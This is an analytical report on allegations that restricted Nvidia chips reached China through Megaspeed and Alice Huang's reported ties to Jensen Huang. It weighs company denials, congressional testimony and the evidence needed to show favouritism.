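### What the companies and China deny

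The denials are more specific than they first appear, and most leave room for part of the claim to be true.

| Who | What they deny | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Selling restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China | A customer diverted chips without Nvidia believing it |
| Megaspeed | Any wrongdoing | Chinese customers lawfully rented its chips abroad |
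| Alibaba | That Apex ever diverted restricted chips | Apex rented computing power from Megaspeed |
| Tencent | Any commercial relationship with Megaspeed or its subsidiaries | Tencent's hosting providers used chips from other companies in the network |
| China's government | The spying allegations | Chinese companies obtained restricted chips |

Megaspeed's denial is the broadest. The company also says the assertions in the press are unsupported by "verifiable evidence", according to Bot Mutiny. It could do much to settle the matter by accounting for its machines, for example by giving investigators their serial numbers and locations. 黃 writes that Megaspeed told the Associated Press that Alice Huang left on August 30, 2025, and no longer held any post there.

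Alibaba denied that Apex diverted chips and said it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights and reputation. The denial is consistent with the account that Apex rented computing power and paid a deposit for it. Tencent's denial about Megaspeed does not cover Century Litong, but Tencent has separately denied owning or operating the Shanghai data centre that Century Litong used.

These denials can all be true if Megaspeed's servers stayed in South-East Asia and other suppliers brought in the restricted hardware found in China. That would still not explain the gap Bloomberg found between Megaspeed's imports and its known data centres.

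### Jensen Huang's testimony

On December 1, Jensen Huang answered questions in private from the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China. In his opening statement, he wrote that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. He added that Megaspeed had not diverted chips there "to the best of my knowledge", Stanciuc reports.

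"Believed" is a narrower standard than knowledge under US export law, which includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if the seller deliberately avoids the facts. Nvidia could therefore have legally known about a diversion even if no one there firmly believed it was happening. Jensen Huang also said more broadly in his statement that he believes Nvidia has complied with every export control and national security law.

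This distinction may explain a criticism that followed the interview. The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused Jensen Huang of "willful blindness" to national security risks, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*. Willful blindness is also a legal term for deliberately avoiding knowledge. The chair may have meant it only as a rebuke, but if investigators could prove willful blindness in the legal sense, Nvidia's lack of firm belief would be a poor defence.

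CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* describes his answers in the nearly 12-hour interview as largely "I do not recall" or "I don't know", whereas he had previously been certain that nobody was smuggling or diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Witnesses have good reason to be cautious, because lying to a congressional investigation is a crime even when they are not under oath. His answers make his earlier assurances less useful as evidence that no chips were diverted, though they don't show that he knew of any diversion.

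His denial that he gave Alice Huang confidential information also has limited bearing on the sales, because he could have helped her company get chips without sharing any, for instance by asking the sales staff to prioritize an order.

Lawmakers from both parties were dissatisfied. Stanciuc writes that after the House interview, some of them told reporters that Jensen Huang had credibility issues and that they also wanted answers from the Trump administration. On December 3 he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, as saying that "our national security was jeopardized". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Jensen Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify chip sales to China. She said the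 main questions were how he had put national security at risk to raise profits and why the government had let him.

In his opening statement, Scott did not mention the $7.5 billion or give any total for sales to Megaspeed. He referred to reports of chips "being diverted to Chinese owned companies" and of Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and called the situation unacceptable. A Chinese-owned company can be outside China, and remote access was generally lawful until two weeks before the hearing. Scott's complaint therefore covers much of Megaspeed's known business even if none of its servers went to China.

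### The spying allegation

US officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, but the Justice Department had not determined whether she did, according to 黃. China calls the accusations groundless and a smear. Jensen Huang told the House committees that he had not believed she was a spy and had never received a defensive intelligence briefing about her. The US government uses such briefings to warn people it thinks a foreign intelligence service may be targeting. If he received none, it is harder to argue that he ignored an official warning.

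In a December 1 article reprinted by AsiaOne, Reuters said it could not independently verify the reports about Jensen Huang, Alice Huang and the alleged smuggling deals, or her alleged links to the Chinese government. The records its reporters had reviewed by then are useful for tracing equipment and money but are less likely to show why someone at Nvidia approved an order. Reuters would probably need internal messages or first-hand witnesses to establish that.

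### Signs of preferential access

The case that the relationship affected sales depends largely on how quickly companies around Alice Huang gained access to Nvidia's chips. Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation in 2023, according to Bloomberg, and later became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. Stanciuc writes in *Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang months before US chip curbs* (2026) that Megaspeed became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, with preferred access to chips, days after a change of ownership in November 2023. Both accounts probably describe the same event, with Bloomberg counting from the reorganisation in November rather than from March, when Alice Huang bought and renamed the company.

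Century Litong had become a preferred partner in October. If both dates are right, Nvidia gave priority status to two companies from the same business circle within about a month. That year is also the earliest for which The Information reports the relationship.

The change of ownership may explain Megaspeed's approval just as well. A Singapore owner took over Megaspeed a month after the US government began requiring licences for buyers with Chinese parent companies, and Nvidia's compliance staff may have been waiting for that change before approving the company. Four days would still be fast for checking a new owner, unless Nvidia had done most of the checking beforehand.

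The other evidence is Alice Huang's reported help with delayed orders and her boast in 2024 that she could summon Jensen Huang. The boast is evidence of how she presented herself, and it may have impressed suppliers even if it was untrue. The reports of her help are hard to assess without a specific order to examine.

Hendrix describes the relationship as undisclosed. If other Nvidia employees did not know about it, they had no reason to favour Alice Huang because of it, and any such favour would have required Jensen Huang to intervene himself.

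Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, despite any influence Alice Huang had. Federal investigators had already asked for the sales records by then, so the ban is weak evidence of how Nvidia treated her before the government took an interest. Better evidence would be how Nvidia's staff handled any concerns about Megaspeed in 2024.

### Alibaba's introduction to Alice Huang

A week after its report on the $7.5 billion, The Information reported that Nvidia's sales team had introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang months before the first US chip controls took effect in 2022. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that the relationship created the business. According to Stanciuc's account of the article, there were two introductions in 2022.

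Alice Huang was then new to renting out computing power. Two of The Information's three sources said that the introductions helped her win Alibaba's business, and that with Alibaba as a customer she obtained bank loans to buy Nvidia chips. Lenders are wary of a new cloud company because its chips lose value quickly and it may never find enough customers. A large customer that commits to renting the chips removes much of this risk, since its payments can cover the loan. Apex's later advance payments helped Megaspeed in a similar way.

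On this account, she got her most valuable commercial contact through Nvidia's sales department. The introductions came before the earliest reported date of her relationship with Jensen Huang and before she bought the company that became Megaspeed. One source said Nvidia introduced Alibaba to other companies for the same purpose, which makes it less likely that she received special treatment. The Information could not identify those companies.

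This evidence has limits. The Information dates the relationship to "at least" 2023, so it could have begun earlier. Jensen Huang may also have known Alice Huang's husband, Kang Wei, since the 2010s, and the sales team could have heard of her through him. The account also relies on unnamed sources in the same publication that reported the $7.5 billion figure. Three people with direct knowledge are better sources than two who know Alice Huang, but readers cannot check either group.

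The word "workaround" in The Information's headline is hard to reconcile with the dates, because Alibaba could still buy A100s in China without a licence when the introductions took place. Nvidia's staff may have been preparing for controls they expected. Alibaba also runs data centres in South-East Asia for customers there, so it may have wanted more capacity for ordinary reasons and found the arrangement more useful after the rules changed.

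According to the report, the introductions were meant to let Alibaba use Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, which US controls did not prevent in 2022. A business built for that purpose had no need to move servers to China, though it could still have done so later, when its customers' needs or the price of chips in China changed.

### Other routes into Nvidia

According to the headline of Morales (2026), *How Shanghai fund manager Kang Wei introduced his wife Alice Huang*, Kang Wei introduced Alice Huang to Jensen Huang and built a "$7.5 billion Nvidia AI GPU smuggling operation". That is a much stronger allegation than The Information's "facilitated". The US government had announced no charges over Megaspeed, and Reuters could not reach Kang Wei when it reported on his companies.

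If Kang Wei did make the introduction, his business contacts may have been enough to give the family access to Nvidia even without the relationship. In that case, the relationship and the chip purchases both came from an older connection. It is also possible that the older connection was of little use until Alice Huang had the chief executive's attention. Records of what Kang Wei's companies bought from Nvidia before 2023, and on what terms, would help show which explanation is right.

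The Information's *Jensen Huang’s Right-Hand Man Oversaw Chip Customers* reports that for years major customers who wanted chips or attention, including Alice Huang, could turn to Jay Puri, Nvidia's longtime sales chief, who has since left that post. The largest customer in a region would normally have a senior contact like this, so her access to Puri is not in itself a sign of favouritism.

But the headline describes Puri as Jensen Huang's "right-hand man", so this route was not fully separate from Jensen Huang. Puri could have helped Alice Huang because she bought a lot of chips, because of her relationship with his boss, or both. The Information's allegation would need evidence that he treated her better than other customers who bought similar amounts.

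### Demand and scarce supply

Chinese companies wanted Nvidia chips whether or not they knew Alice Huang. The Department of Justice says it has charged 17 defendants, across six investigations under the Trump administration, in connection with alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. Reuters also found Chinese projects built around restricted Nvidia chips, and did not report any link between them and Alice Huang or Megaspeed. Alibaba could presumably have rented from another of the companies that Nvidia reportedly introduced to it.

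Strong demand weakens the claim that the relationship caused the whole $7.5 billion in sales, but doesn't rule out that it contributed. A contact inside Nvidia is especially valuable when many buyers compete for too few chips, so the relationship might explain why these particular companies got them.

During the shortage, the relationship could have led to sales to Megaspeed without increasing Nvidia's total sales. Suppose Nvidia had 1,000 H100s available in early 2024 and ten customers who would each take all of them. If Nvidia had sold them to Megaspeed as a favour, another customer would have had to wait, and Nvidia would still have sold 1,000 chips that month. The favour would have changed who received the chips, and perhaps which country benefited. An extra customer would have clearly meant extra revenue only once supply caught up with demand.

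Warren charges that Jensen Huang risked national security to raise profits. During the shortage, Nvidia had little to gain financially from selling to Megaspeed in particular, because it could sell the same chips elsewhere. It had more to gain from remaining able to sell to Chinese customers over the long term. The national security concern does not depend on profit, because a chip that reaches a forbidden user is a problem even if Nvidia could have sold it to someone else for the same price.

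### Evidence of coincidence, help and cause

The dates alone show that the relationship coincided with the sales. The Information reports that the relationship began in 2023 or earlier, and import records show Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary buying heavily from June 2024 on. The main uncertainty is when the relationship ended, since some of the imports came after Alice Huang's reported departure from Megaspeed.

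To show that the relationship facilitated sales, investigators would need to find at least one order that Nvidia or a supplier treated differently because of it. A message from Jensen Huang asking staff to help Alice Huang would be strong evidence, especially if Nvidia's records showed the order moving up the queue soon afterwards. Testimony from an employee who gave her priority because of the relationship would be too. A message that mentioned only Megaspeed would be weaker evidence, because chief executives often step in for large customers.

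Proof that the relationship secured one order would not show that it secured the others. The largest single H100 order in the Megaspeed records that Reuters reviewed was worth $578 million, less than 8 per cent of $7.5 billion, so even clear proof that the relationship secured that order would leave most of the total unexplained.

The claim that the relationship led to the sales is the hardest to prove, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the relationship. The other companies that Nvidia reportedly introduced to Alibaba would make a good comparison, because they had the same supplier and potential customer but presumably no personal tie to Jensen Huang. If they waited months for partner status while Megaspeed waited days, and received a much smaller share of the chips they ordered, the relationship would be a plausible explanation. If Nvidia treated them all alike,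 its wish to serve Alibaba would be a better explanation. The comparison would have to allow for the companies' differences in size, financing and ownership.

Nvidia should have most of the necessary records, including its lists of cloud partners, its decisions on who received scarce chips and its executives' messages. The Justice Department and the lawyers hired by Nvidia's independent directors can request them. Scott told Jensen Huang at the Senate hearing that he would also demand that Nvidia preserve all documents and correspondence on the matter, even those it considered tangential.
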